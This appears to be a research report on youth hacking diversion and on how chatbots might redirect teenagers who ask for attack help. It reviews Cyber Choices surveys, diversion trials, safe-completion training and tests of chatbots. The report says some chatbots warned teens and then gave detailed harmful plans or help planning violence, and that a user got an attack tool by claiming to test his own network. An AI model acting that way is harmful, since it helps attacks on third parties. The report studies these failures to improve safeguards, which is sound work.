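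Most attendees said the day had motivated them to use their skills well. But the researchers also saw participants boast about criminal skills, and some speakers talked about the young people as if they were cybercriminals. One speaker demonstrated a hacking device without stressing that using it requires permission. If social learning theories are right, bringing together young people at risk of hacking could teach some of them the wrong things. Andriessen and colleagues recommend that an organisation outside the justice system run the event, with teachers leading the groups. Nobody had yet measured the event's effect on offending.

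### What British recipients reported

Bada and colleagues ran the main study of whether the British measures change behaviour. In early 2020 they invited 182 people who had received a letter, visit or workshop since March 2018 to complete an anonymous survey. Only 23 people, about 13 percent, gave usable answers. The response rate was 38 percent among people regional police had contacted individually, but 10 percent or less among booter customers police had contacted in two large operations.

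In the survey, people reported how often they had done each of 14 things, such as booting, cheating in games or using malicious software, before and after police contacted them. The researchers scored each answer from 0 for never to 4 for daily and added up the scores.

| Group | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Attended a workshop (12 people) | 10.8 | 0.5 |
| Visit or letter only (11 people) | 2.6 | 0.6 |

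The fall was statistically significant in both groups. Of the 20 people who answered the questions about their later behaviour, 14 said they had done none of these things since, and nobody's score had risen. Among individual activities, the fall was significant for denial-of-service attacks, game cheating, and having or using malicious software.

Workshops had no significant advantage over visits and letters. The workshop group's offending score fell further, but it started higher, mostly because one person reported a lot of offending. Ten of the 12 workshop attendees had also received a police visit, so the comparison mainly tests whether a workshop adds anything to a visit. The study had so few people that it could have missed a real benefit.

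Respondents learned about the law. Only nine of 22 had been fairly or very aware of the Computer Misuse Act beforehand. Afterwards, the same was true of all ten workshop attendees who answered, 16 of 20 people who had been visited, and ten of 14 who had received a letter.

Twelve of the 23 said the contact made them think they were more likely to be caught if they offended. But people who thought detection likely did not report significantly less offending afterwards than those who thought it unlikely, and the same was true of people who expected severe consequences. This is weak evidence against the theory that the chance of being caught deters people, because most respondents reported no later offending, which left little variation for fear of arrest to explain.

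### Why the survey can't show cause

Everyone in the survey had received some kind of police contact, so the survey can't show what would have happened without it. Many young hackers stop on their own, and police may reach them when they are about to. The typical respondent had first got involved three or four years before the survey. Of the 16 explanations people gave for stopping or cutting down, three mentioned the police contact directly and seven mentioned the law or the harm they had caused. The other six were unrelated or earlier reasons, such as growing up. One person had stopped before the warning and wrote that the police "took a while to show up (years after)".

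The people who replied may also have differed from those who didn't. The National Crime Agency forwarded the invitations, and someone still breaking the law had good reason to ignore a letter from the police. Respondents had to remember what they had done, often more than a year earlier, and could play down anything recent.

An example with invented numbers shows how misleading a survey result could be. Suppose police contact 1,000 young hackers, 700 of whom would have stopped anyway, and the contact persuades another 50 to stop. Researchers then survey all 1,000. If 16 percent of the 750 who stopped reply, and 8 percent of the 250 who didn't, the researchers get 120 replies from the first group and 20 from the second. They would find that 86 percent of respondents had stopped, although the contact changed the behaviour of only 5 percent of the hackers the police contacted.

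Bada and colleagues recommend a randomised trial comparing workshops with visits and letters. That would compare the measures fairly, but testing whether contact works at all would require a group that police left alone. Such a trial would also need about 1,250 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in reoffending from 30 to 25 percent. The National Crime Agency counted only 1,041 referrals between 2017 and 2025.

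### Evidence from other youth crime

Criminologists have run many randomised trials of diversion for teenagers who commit minor offences, and the Campbell Collaboration, a research network, has published two systematic reviews that pool such studies. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg (2010), in *Formal System Processing of Juveniles*, combined 29 experiments with a total of 7,304 young people. Each experiment randomly assigned some of them to go through the juvenile justice system and others to be diverted, either to a programme such as counselling or home. Wilson, Brennan and Olaghere (2018), in *Police‐initiated diversion for youth to prevent future delinquent behavior*, combined 19 studies, 13 of them randomised, in which police diverted young people before any charge.

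Petrosino and colleagues report their results as a standardised mean difference, which measures the gap between two groups in standard deviations, while Wilson and colleagues use the odds ratio, which divides one group's odds of reoffending by the other's. The table gives both as approximate numbers of reoffenders, based on the assumption that about half of the young people reoffend. The figures for processing come from Petrosino and colleagues' 2013 summary of their review.

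| Comparison | Reported effect | Reoffenders per 100 young people |
|---|---|---|
| Formal processing instead of any diversion | −0.11 | 5 or 6 more |
| Formal processing instead of release alone | −0.04 | 2 more |
| Formal processing instead of a diversion programme | −0.16 | 8 more |
| Police-led diversion instead of formal processing | Odds ratio 0.77 | 6 fewer |

Both reviews favour diversion, but the effects are small. The range of uncertainty around Petrosino and colleagues' overall estimate just includes zero, though their estimate at the longest follow-up was larger (−0.15) and clearly different from zero. Wilson and colleagues found a similar effect (an odds ratio of 0.82) in the studies least open to bias. The reviews share several experiments, so their results are not independent.

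One explanation for these results is *labelling*. If a court declares a teenager a delinquent, parents, teachers and police may start treating them as one, and the teenager may begin to act like one. Another explanation is that minor offenders meet more serious ones in the justice system. Either could apply to a young hacker, and a conviction might also keep them out of security jobs that would have used their skills.

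It is less clear whether a programme works better than simply sending a young person home. Petrosino and colleagues' figures suggest that it does, since processing does worse when compared with a programme than when compared with release. But Wilson and colleagues found no significant difference between diversion with and without a referral to services. Pappas and Dent (2021), in *The 40-year debate*, pooled 48 earlier reviews and found that programmes reduced reoffending slightly on average. Meulen, Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Letting Work What Works*, also found a small overall benefit from Dutch youth justice programmes. Cognitive behavioural therapy and a sports-based programme seemed to work, but social skills training did not.

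Trying to frighten teenagers is riskier. In "Scared Straight" programmes, teenagers visit a prison and inmates tell them, often aggressively, what life there is like. Randomised trials have found that these visits tend to increase offending. Bada and colleagues also cite evidence that boot camps and short, harsh spells in custody can make reoffending more likely. A polite visit from a cybercrime officer is much milder, but these results are a reason not to assume that a more frightening warning works better.

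Applying these findings to hackers is an inference, because most of the experiments took place in the United States in the 1970s and 1980s and concerned ordinary delinquency. Wilson and colleagues add that the studies seldom recorded what police said, so a teenager might have understood diversion as a last chance or as an offer of help.

### Drawing in people who would have stopped anyway

The Campbell reviews compare diversion with court. They don't show that diversion is better than leaving someone alone, and most young people who break a computer law never reach court. Critics of diversion worry about *net-widening*, which happens when a programme brings in people whom the authorities would otherwise have ignored. Petrosino and colleagues warn that their results don't support extending diversion to such people. Wilson and colleagues also warn that a young person who misses an appointment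 or breaks another condition of diversion may end up in the justice system as a result.

Cyber Choices could easily draw in young people whom police would otherwise leave alone. According to the National Crime Agency's survey, a fifth of children aged 10 to 16 break the Computer Misuse Act, far more than police could prosecute. *Know their digital world* (2026), a Cyber Choices flyer for parents, lists "Cheating/Modding online games" and "Breaking IT rules" alongside hacking, though cheating in a game may break only the game's terms of service. The Derbyshire toolkit's signs of a strong interest in computing include having several email addresses and spending most free time alone with a computer. The toolkit tells adults to weigh these signs alongside other vulnerabilities, but the signs describe many ordinary teenagers.

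The seven-year-old is an extreme case. Children under ten can't be prosecuted in England, so the programme wasn't diverting him from prosecution. He and his mother may well have benefited, but the police also record details of each referral on their systems.

Suppose a programme takes 100 young people, 20 of whom would otherwise have gone to court and 80 of whom the authorities would have ignored. If diversion cuts reoffending among the 20 from 50 to 44 percent, it prevents about one of them from reoffending. If police contact leads 2 percent of the 80 to offend when they otherwise would not have, the programme does slightly more harm than good. If it instead steers 2 percent of them away from crime, the programme's benefit more than doubles. Nobody has measured which of these effects is closer to what happens with hackers.

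Supporters of early contact can answer that a few young hackers do enormous damage. The toolkit describes a boy from Leicestershire who taught himself to hack at home, became isolated after his school expelled him, joined a hacking group and eventually broke into a government agency. No diversion scheme for hackers existed at the time, and the toolkit suggests that one might have changed his course. But the signs are much easier to see in hindsight. Many isolated teenagers who are good with computers never hack anyone, and a programme that looked for all of them would mostly find people who didn't need its help.

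### What a chatbot could supply

Of the three factors that the evidence suggests might help, the best supported is *avoiding a criminal label*, since this is the main thing the diverted teenagers in the Campbell experiments shared. A chatbot's refusal usually leaves no police record, and only the user sees it. The model can also avoid treating the user as a criminal, which some speakers at the Dutch event failed to do. Some of this advantage would disappear if the provider reported the user to the police.

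Hack_Right and the British workshops add *a lawful outlet for skill*. Of the 12 workshop attendees who answered the survey, two had since entered capture-the-flag competitions, where players solve security puzzles on practice systems. Others reported an apprenticeship, a full-time job and an online course. These outcomes are encouraging, but they don't show that the outlet reduced crime, and people who were giving up hacking anyway may have been the most eager to take it. A chatbot can suggest a competition and help someone prepare for it, but it can't offer an internship or persuade an employer to hire a teenager with a police warning.

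Of the things diversion programmes offer, a respectful adult is the one chatbots are least able to supply. Of the 19 people who answered questions about how the police had treated them, 18 felt listened to and all 19 were satisfied. This may help explain why they took the contact calmly, although people with better opinions of the police didn't report significantly less offending. A chatbot can be courteous and patient, but it can't visit the family or ask a month later how things are going. One respondent had got involved "because I felt worthless and depressed and lonely". An officer or teacher who met that person could have noticed and found help, whereas a chatbot would have only what the person typed. New America lists mentoring and a sense of belonging among the features of promising programmes, and both depend largely on other people.

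A chatbot has one clear advantage over the police in that it can respond when a young person is tempted to offend. Police usually learn about a young hacker after an offence, sometimes years after. Sixteen of the 23 respondents said they had got involved at least partly through their own research, and a teenager doing that research today may well ask a chatbot before any adult knows about it.

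## Redirecting the user in the model's reply

When a teenager asks a chatbot for help with an attack, the chatbot's reply may be the only response they get from anyone before they carry it out. The reply can include much more than a refusal without helping with the attack, and what it includes could affect whether the teenager loses interest or looks for help elsewhere.

### Four replies to one request

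Suppose the 15-year-old gamer gives the winner's username and asks how to knock that player offline. The table shows four invented replies.

| Reply | Sample wording | What the teenager gets |
|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | "I can't help with that." | Nothing |
| Refusal with reasons | "I can't help with that. Knocking someone offline is a crime in most countries, even in a game, and it can cut off everyone else in their house." | The law and the harm, but nothing to do next |
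| Safe partial help | "I won't explain how to do it. In general, these attacks send so much traffic to a connection that nothing else gets through. If it ever happens to you, your internet provider can help." | A general explanation and some protection |
| Redirection | "I won't help knock them offline. If you think they cheated, I can help you report them to the game's publisher. If you want to know how attacks work, some free sites have practice computers you're allowed to attack." | Two lawful things to do |

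All four withhold the name of a booter, any code, and help finding the rival's address. A real reply might combine several of them, since a redirection can also give a reason.

Redirection only works if the alternative appeals to the user. A practice site would have little appeal for a gamer who wants to beat a particular rival tonight, so the sample reply first suggests reporting the rival. The same site might have suited the Year 11 pupils who broke into their school's system to test their skills. Competitions offer status, and bug bounties, which are rewards companies pay for reports of weaknesses in their systems, offer money. However, a beginner may find no weaknesses and could break the law by testing a system the scheme doesn't cover. A lonely or depressed teenager may need a support service more than any of these.

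These pairings are inferences from the motives that young hackers report, and nobody seems to have tested them. The user's motive is often unclear, but the model can start with a question about what happened and make suggestions after the user answers.

### How developers train such replies

OpenAI used to train its models mainly to decide whether to answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* gives an example of how unreliable this was. An older model, o3, gave full technical details for igniting a firework material from a distance when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused a blunter request for the same details.

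The company's newer method, which it used for GPT-5 in August 2025, evaluates the model's answer instead of the user's request. The model first learns from examples of three kinds of reply. It answers harmless requests directly. For restricted topics, it gives a *safe completion*, which is general information without usable instructions. When even that would be unsafe, it politely declines, gives a brief reason and suggests some alternatives.

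The model then writes its own replies, and automatic graders score each one from 0 to 1 for safety (*s*) and helpfulness (*h*). Helpfulness includes offering good alternatives as well as doing what the user asked. The reward is the product of the two scores:

*r* = *h* × *s*

With invented scores, replies to the gamer might compare as follows.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
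| Working attack instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with good alternatives | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Alternatives plus a few usable details | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |

The formula encourages the model to redirect the user, because a bare refusal receives almost no reward. But it can also give a higher reward to a reply that reveals a little harmful information than to one that reveals none, if the graders consider the lapse minor.

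OpenAI compared two models that differed only in this part of their training, using about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users. The new method made replies to dual-use requests safer. It did slightly worse than refusal training on clearly malicious requests about illegal activity, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly minor.

The largest gain was in helpfulness on malicious requests, where safe replies improved by more than one point on a four-point scale. A bare refusal scores 1, safety advice 2 and a concrete alternative 3, so the model had learned to offer more than a bare refusal. Human reviewers also found the new model's reply more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and the old model's in 30 percent. These are all judgments of the text. The researchers didn't follow the people who had made the requests, so they couldn't tell whether anyone took up an alternative.

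Under the policy behind this training, a model should politely refuse once a user states a harmful aim, even if the user asks only for general information. A gamer who asks how booting works could get an explanation, but the model would refuse if the gamer named a victim. A teenager can learn to leave out the victim, but the reply should still contain no usable instructions.

*Oyster-I* (2025) puts more emphasis on the user's state of mind. It presents a model trained to anticipate how a user will react and guide them towards a safe outcome, an approach it calls "constructive safety alignment". The paper argues that a simple refusal may lead a distressed person to repeat the request, escalate, or move to an unsafe platform. That resembles malign displacement, but the paper offers it as a possibility, and its example is someone thinking of self-harm. Applying it to a teenager who wants to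 hack is a further inference. The model came close to GPT-5 on a test of constructive replies that its developers designed.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) aims to add an explanation and constructive alternatives to the refusal, rather than replace the refusal with safe content. This design seems better for the gamer, who might think the request was acceptable if the reply went straight to practice sites without an explicit refusal to help with the attack.

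### What providers' rules promise teenagers

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's published framework for how its models should behave. Under this framework, the assistant should refuse when a user asks it to "facilitate illicit behaviour", according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. For users under 18, OpenAI adds that riskier conversations should lead to stronger guardrails, safer alternatives and encouragement to seek trusted support offline. If the models follow this guidance, a teenager who asks for help with an attack should get something close to the redirection in the first table.

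In August 2026 OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that users get this version automatically if they give their age as 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* lists subjects it handles more cautiously, including graphic violence, risky viral challenges and unhealthy dieting. Hacking isn't on the list, but the general rule against helping with illegal activity still applies.

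Written rules are a poor guide to what a teenager will see. *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, an American group that studies children's use of technology, found that most of the new version's safeguards failed. The chatbot talked to teenagers like a friend and did not alert parents when users mentioned suicide. Fortune (2026) describes an earlier test by another watchdog, in which ChatGPT typically warned supposed teenagers about drugs or extreme diets but then gave them detailed plans.

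Neither test was about hacking, but the replies that gave a warning and then a detailed plan show that a reply can sound responsible and still withhold nothing. A grader who checked only for a warning or a helpline number would pass such a reply.

### reThink: few clicks, fewer searches

The closest field evidence on redirection comes from reThink, a chatbot that Prichard and colleagues helped to plan. It launched in March 2022 on Pornhub, a legal pornography site, for users in Britain. The site's owner, Aylo, keeps a list of more than 28,000 banned search terms, according to the Internet Watch Foundation, the child protection charity that built the chatbot. Anyone who searched for one of these terms saw the chatbot and a warning that sexual images of children are illegal. Both referred users to Stop It Now, an anonymous service for people worried about their own sexual interest in children.

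The warning had already run for a year without the chatbot. The chatbot used prewritten replies, not generative AI, and about 80 percent of the people who engaged with it only pressed its buttons. *reThink Chatbot Evaluation* (Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues, 2024) covers the results until August 2023.

| Step | Number | Share of displays |
|---|---|---|
| The site displayed the chatbot | About 2.8 million | |
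| A user asked for information about the service | 1,656 | 1 in 1,700 |
| A user clicked through to its website | 490 | 1 in 5,700 |
| A call or chat with the helpline mentioned a warning or chatbot | 68 | 1 in 41,000 |

The chatbot was displayed 2.8 million times and got 490 clicks, so by this measure almost everyone ignored the offer of help. The true rates could be somewhat higher, because the partners' counts conflict and the same person could see the chatbot many times, but the service was still not popular.

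The search data are more encouraging. The evaluators compared the share of all British searches on the site that triggered the warning across three Julys.

| Month | What users saw | Searches that triggered the warning |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Warning only | 0.101% |
| July 2022 | Warning and chatbot | 0.080% |
| July 2023 | Warning only, chatbot switched off | 0.088% |

The share was about 20 percent lower with the chatbot than a year before, and it rose about 9 percent after the site switched the chatbot off. This rise is the best evidence that the chatbot itself had an effect, since the long-term trend was downward and should have produced another fall.

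This evidence isn't very strong, though. The site had reworded the warning twice in the two months before it switched the chatbot off, and the off period lasted only four weeks. After the chatbot returned in August 2023, the share of warned searches did not differ significantly from its level in the earlier warning-only period. If the chatbot had been keeping searches down, the share should have fallen below that level again.

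Scanlan and colleagues also report that 82 percent of the sessions with a warning had only one, which they interpret as a sign that people stopped. But a session was one browser's history on one device, and 69 percent of these lasted less than a day. Someone who returned in a private window would have counted as a new person. The evaluators also had no data from before the warning began, so they couldn't tell how many people would have made only one such search without it.

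Some of the behaviour looks like benign displacement. In about 797,000 sessions, the first action was a search that triggered the warning. These users usually stayed on the site and watched roughly as many of its videos as other warned users. The evaluators couldn't see whether any of them later looked for illegal material elsewhere.

A small group of 5,637 sessions kept triggering warnings and showed no sign of stopping. Users also responded less to the chatbot over time, most noticeably after the first three months. The evaluators suspect that many "new" sessions came from people who had seen the same message before. Four of the five evaluators had written the literature review behind the project, so an independent team might have read the ambiguous results less favourably.

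#### Lessons for a hacking chatbot

One practical problem with reThink would also matter for hacking. People used the chatbot most at 10 pm, but the helpline closed by 9 pm. Redirecting hackers to an online practice site avoids this problem because the site is open all night, but redirecting them to a youth worker or police officer does not.

The chatbot also handled typed messages badly. About half of the typed conversations that the evaluators could examine went wrong in some way. Users swore at it, insisted that they had done nothing illegal, or asked how to get rid of it. One asked why he was attracted to young girls and needed a much better answer than a prewritten menu could give. Current language models should handle such messages more easily, though they may also produce a harmful reply that a menu never would.

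The comparison between reThink and an AI model's reply to a would-be hacker is an inference. Most of reThink's users were presumably adults who wanted to watch something, and the site could immediately offer them plenty of legal material. It is harder to offer a lawful substitute to someone who wants revenge on a rival.

### Redirecting people who search for extremism

Campaigns against extremism have used similar ideas for longer. The Redirect Method, which Google's Jigsaw unit developed with outside partners in the 2010s, places adverts beside the results of searches for extremist material. People who click see videos that contradict the propaganda they were looking for. The method doesn't block the search results, whereas a chatbot can refuse a request and suggest an alternative in the same reply.

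There is little evidence that such adverts prevent violence. In *The Exploration of Dialogue-Based AI Interventions in P/CVE*, Blasiak (2026) reviews online work against violent extremism and finds promising engagement figures but no clear sign of lasting effects. A click could come from a journalist, or from a convinced extremist who wants to mock the video. Even when someone who is wavering clicks, the contact usually ends with the video. Blasiak argues that people change through repeated contact and trust, which a single advert can't provide.

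Chatbots might do better because they can continue a conversation. Some mental health chatbots based on cognitive behavioural therapy have encouraged people to seek help offline, but researchers have hardly tested this on people drawn to extremism. In 2025 Blasiak's team held workshops and interviews with people who work to prevent violence. The participants all wanted chatbots to lead users to human help, not replace it. They also worried that a badly timed message, or discovering that a supposed person was a machine, could permanently put someone off asking for help.

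For young hackers, the same advice suggests that a model should be open about being a machine and mention a human contact early. It also suggests keeping that contact optional, since a teenager who feels steered into a police programme may stop talking.

### Would-be attackers and discouragement

In March 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of how ten chatbots respond to people who seem to be planning violence. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in 18 scenarios, such as school shootings and political assassinations, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. In each conversation, two messages hinted at a violent motive and two more asked for practical help. The test produced 720 replies, 72 from each chatbot, according to Gizmodo's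 *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence*.

The researchers scored refusal and discouragement separately. A reply counted as discouraging only if it recognised the violent intent, warned about safety, morality or the law, and urged the user to stop, according to Security Magazine's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes* (2026). Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that Claude discouraged users in 76 percent of replies and often gave details of crisis helplines. The average for all ten chatbots was 12 percent, so the other nine averaged about 5 percent.

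Refusing a request and discouraging the user are separate behaviors, and a model can do either without the other. Snapchat's My AI refused 54 percent of the time but didn't reliably discourage users. Claude refused in 49 of its 72 replies and discouraged the user in about 55, so at least six replies must have discouraged the user without refusing outright. Security Magazine notes that some chatbots tried to talk users out of violence and then gave them the information anyway.

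The 76 percent figure describes Claude's replies, not their effect on users. None of the testers was planning an attack, so the test couldn't show whether the replies would dissuade anyone. OpenAI called the methods "flawed and misleading", and Google said it had since replaced the model tested. Gizmodo also considered the study limited in scope and statistical rigour. The results are a year old and concern violence, which a model may recognise more easily than hacking.

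One of Claude's refusals shows how difficult these replies are to word. Claude listed the user's earlier questions, expressed "serious concerns about your intentions" and then gave crisis contacts. That seems right for someone planning a stabbing, but a 14-year-old who had asked three clumsy questions about passwords could feel accused by the same reply. Earlier experiments suggest that users resent moral judgment.

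Researchers have also begun to test longer conversations about grievances. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) describes the Elevate benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation used to test 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising a user.

### The case for redirection

A curious teenager who gets only a refusal still has the same question and now has a reason to ask it somewhere else. In the earlier example, ten of the 100 refused users went to a hacking forum and committed further offences, and the refusals prevented 48 percent of the harm. If a better reply kept five of those ten away from the forum, the share of harm prevented would rise to 58 percent, even if all five still carried out their original attacks by other means.

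Redirection and partial help also inconvenience innocent users less than refusal does. Of the 10,000 imaginary people who asked about flooding a network, 9,990 had no plan to attack anyone. Most of them would find a general explanation useful, and the ten attackers would learn little from it that they couldn't find with a search engine. Partial help therefore makes most sense when the user's intent is unclear. It is less useful when someone has named a victim, because a general explanation doesn't answer the request and the user already knows roughly what the attack does.

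An alternative can be worth offering even if few people accept it. The reThink figures suggest that people may stop searching without clicking on the offer of help. In the experiment on the fake pornography site, an offer of support worked about as well as a police warning. The offer might work by making people pause, whatever it contains.

### The case against it

The most serious objection to lawful practice is that breaking into a practice computer teaches skills that work just as well on unlawful targets, such as a school's computers. A teenager who was too unskilled to do much harm may become skilled enough to do it.

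Redirection can reduce the number of offenders without reducing the harm. In an invented example, 40 of 100 refused teenagers would carry out an attack after a bare refusal, but only 35 would after redirection. If ten of those 35 have also spent time on a practice site and each now does 50 percent more harm, the total harm is 25 + 10 × 1.5 = 40, the same as after a bare refusal.

Supporters of suggesting hacking practice sites can reply that the sites are free and easy to find, and that police programmes already recommend similar activities. A chatbot's suggestion therefore adds only the skill a teenager would not have learned otherwise. This argument works well for a teenager who loves computers and would have found the sites anyway. It is weaker for a gamer with no interest in security, so a model should probably not suggest hacking practice to someone whose only motive is revenge.

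Redirection gets harder when the teenager accepts the offer and returns for help with an exercise. The model then has to explain how to attack a computer the user is allowed to attack, but it can't verify whether the address belongs to a practice site or a school. One novice in the Talos logs got his attack tool after claiming to be testing his own network. A provider could limit detailed help to exercises on well-known practice platforms, but a user could still apply the method elsewhere. Refusing all such help would make the redirection look insincere.

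Redirection can also become a lecture. A user who asks one short question and gets several paragraphs on ethics, careers and counselling may read none of it. The sample reply in the first table has three sentences, and adding more links would probably make each link less noticeable.

People with a firm plan will mostly ignore an alternative. The Addis Ababa hacker, for example, had no obvious use for a beginners' competition. This is a reason to keep the other safeguards, but it doesn't count against redirection, because a bare refusal wouldn't have satisfied him either.

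### A trial of the four replies

None of this evidence compares different refusals of the same hacking request and then follows the users. A provider could do that by extending the trial of warnings described earlier to all four replies. When a user first asked for help attacking somebody else's system, the provider would automatically assign their account one style of reply for the whole trial, so that the style didn't change from one message to the next.

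The researchers should separate requests with a stated victim from unclear ones, since partial help may suit only the unclear ones. They would also need to measure several outcomes, because no single outcome captures everything.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking on a suggested link | The user noticed the offer | Whether it changed anything |
| Finishing a beginner's exercise within a month | The user took up a lawful activity | Attacks by people who also practise |
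| Making another clearly malicious request within 90 days | Behaviour on this service | Users who went elsewhere |
| Answering an anonymous survey after six months | Attacks and tools used elsewhere | People who don't reply or don't tell the truth |

Clicks on the link would be the easiest data to collect and the most misleading. Suppose 1,000 users get a redirection, another 1,000 get a bare refusal, and 300 in each group make another malicious request. The redirection has changed nothing. But if 100 of the redirected users clicked and only 10 of them asked again, the rate is 10 percent among those who clicked and 32 percent among the other 900. The link appears to work because the least committed users were the most willing to click. The researchers should therefore compare everyone assigned to each reply, whether or not they clicked.

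Counting repeat requests introduces a different bias. Kireyev found that refusals sometimes lead users to leave. If bare refusals send more people to other services, the provider will see fewer repeat requests from the users who received them and may conclude that bare refusals work best. A friendly reply that keeps users talking gives them more chances to make malicious requests that the provider can see. Only the survey or another outside measure could correct for this.

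Detecting a fall in repeat requests from 30 to 25 percent would take about 1,250 users for each reply, as in the proposed trial of police contact. Comparing three replies with a bare refusal increases the risk of a false positive, and the standard correction for this raises the number to about 1,670 users in each of the four groups, or nearly 6,700 in all. The effect on actual attacks would be much harder to study. If 2 percent of users later attacked someone and redirection cut this to 1.5 percent, a single comparison would need nearly 11,000 people in each group, and all of them would have to be willing to answer honestly.

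#### Ethical limits

No group in the trial should get working help with an attack, so the trial could compare ways of refusing but could not compare refusal with full compliance. The researchers should remove anyone who mentions self-harm or an immediate threat to another person from the trial and make sure they get the best available response. An independent ethics board should be able to stop the trial early if one reply seems to provoke users. Survey participants should also be told who could see their answers, because a promise of anonymity would be worthless if the provider could match an admission to an account.

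Consent is hardest to arrange for teenagers, the group that matters most here. Researchers normally ask a parent before studying a 15-year-old, but asking would reveal what the teenager had typed. Skipping consent would mean experimenting on children without anyone's permission, although companies routinely test different wordings on their users. A provider could begin with adults aged 18 to 24 and recruit younger teenagers through Cyber Choices, where parents already know why their child is there. However, those teenagers have already met a police officer and may respond differently from one who is using a chatbot alone.

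## Knowing who is asking: age checks, identity checks and reports to police

A link to a practice site may suit a curious 14-year-old, but it is wasted on someone who steals records for a living. To treat them differently, a provider has to tell them apart from an account and a conversation. As of late 2026, providers estimate users' ages from their behaviour, check identity documents, and search conversations for signs of harmful plans. Age estimates and identity documents don't show whether a user intends to commit a crime.

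### Estimating a user's age

In January 2026, OpenAI started using a model in ChatGPT to estimate whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how they use it over time and what age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about. If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it applies the teen settings.

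The estimate can change, so someone's account may move to the teen version after months in the adult one. An adult can leave the teen version by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. People who would rather not verify can keep using the teen version.

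ChatGPT's age-detection system mistakes some minors for adults and some adults for minors. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the system at times misclassified about 12 percent of minors as adults. About 100 million minors were using ChatGPT each week, so that rate would put about 12 million of them in the adult version. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom resented having to give more personal details to leave it.

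A teenager who wants fewer restrictions can also give a false date of birth. The Youth AI Safety Institute, a unit of Common Sense Media, registered test accounts as adults for its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* and used them for many days. None switched to the teen version, even after testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. The test suggests that lying at sign-up often works, though it doesn't give an error rate for real teenagers, whose accounts have longer histories.

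A wrong age estimate currently makes little difference for hacking, because helping with an attack breaks the rules for adults too. The 15-year-old gamer should get a refusal in either version. OpenAI's new tests of its models' behaviour with minors cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content, but not hacking.

In October 2026 OpenAI said it was working on stricter limits on information that could be misused for violence. The limits would apply to users it believes are under 18, "even if their chats show no signs of violent intent", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A similar rule for hacking would be easy to write, but it would withhold security lessons from the teenagers whom police programmes try to interest in security work. Anyone who had lied about their age would also escape it.

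### Why most flagged users are innocent

Users who mean harm are harder to find than minors, mainly because they are so rare. In an invented example, 100,000 people ask a model about computer security, and 100 of them mean harm. A detector that catches 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else would flag 90 people who mean harm and 1,998 who don't.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
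|---|---|---|---|
| Mean harm | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Innocent | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,088 | 97,912 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,088 people flagged, 1,998 are innocent, or about 96 percent. In general, if a share *b* of users mean harm, the detector catches a share *d* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then:

share of flagged users who mean harm = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

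The result depends heavily on the base rate, *b*. ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users, and roughly one in ten is a minor. If an age detector had the same 90 and 2 percent rates, about 83 percent of the accounts it flagged would belong to minors. A misuse detector could do as well if the provider applied it only to a riskier group, such as users who name a victim, and one in ten of that group intended harm.

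Human review also helps. Suppose reviewers keep 90 percent of the real cases and dismiss 95 percent of the false ones. That leaves 81 people who mean harm and about 100 who don't, so 55 percent of the remaining users are still innocent. Reviewers may do worse, since they read the same conversations that the software misclassified.

Before review, there are 22 innocent people for every real attacker, so a response is worthwhile only if the good it does with an attacker is at least 22 times the harm it does to an innocent user. A short warning could easily meet that standard, but reporting a child to the police probably could not. After review, there are about 1.2 innocent people for every attacker, which makes a stronger response easier to justify.

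### What happens after a flag

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles cases involving violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context, including how the user has behaved over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. A ban may cover the user's other accounts, and the company tries to stop the user from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

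OpenAI tells the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get a notice if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. The notice contains only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, and they can't read the conversations.

None of these criteria sets a threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) warn that people who break the rules or get around safeguards may lose access or face "other penalties". The young gamer would probably get a refusal, and perhaps a ban after repeated attempts. Wanting to knock a rival offline is neither a threat of violence nor a sign of acute distress, so under these criteria there would normally be no reason to tell the police or the teenager's parents.

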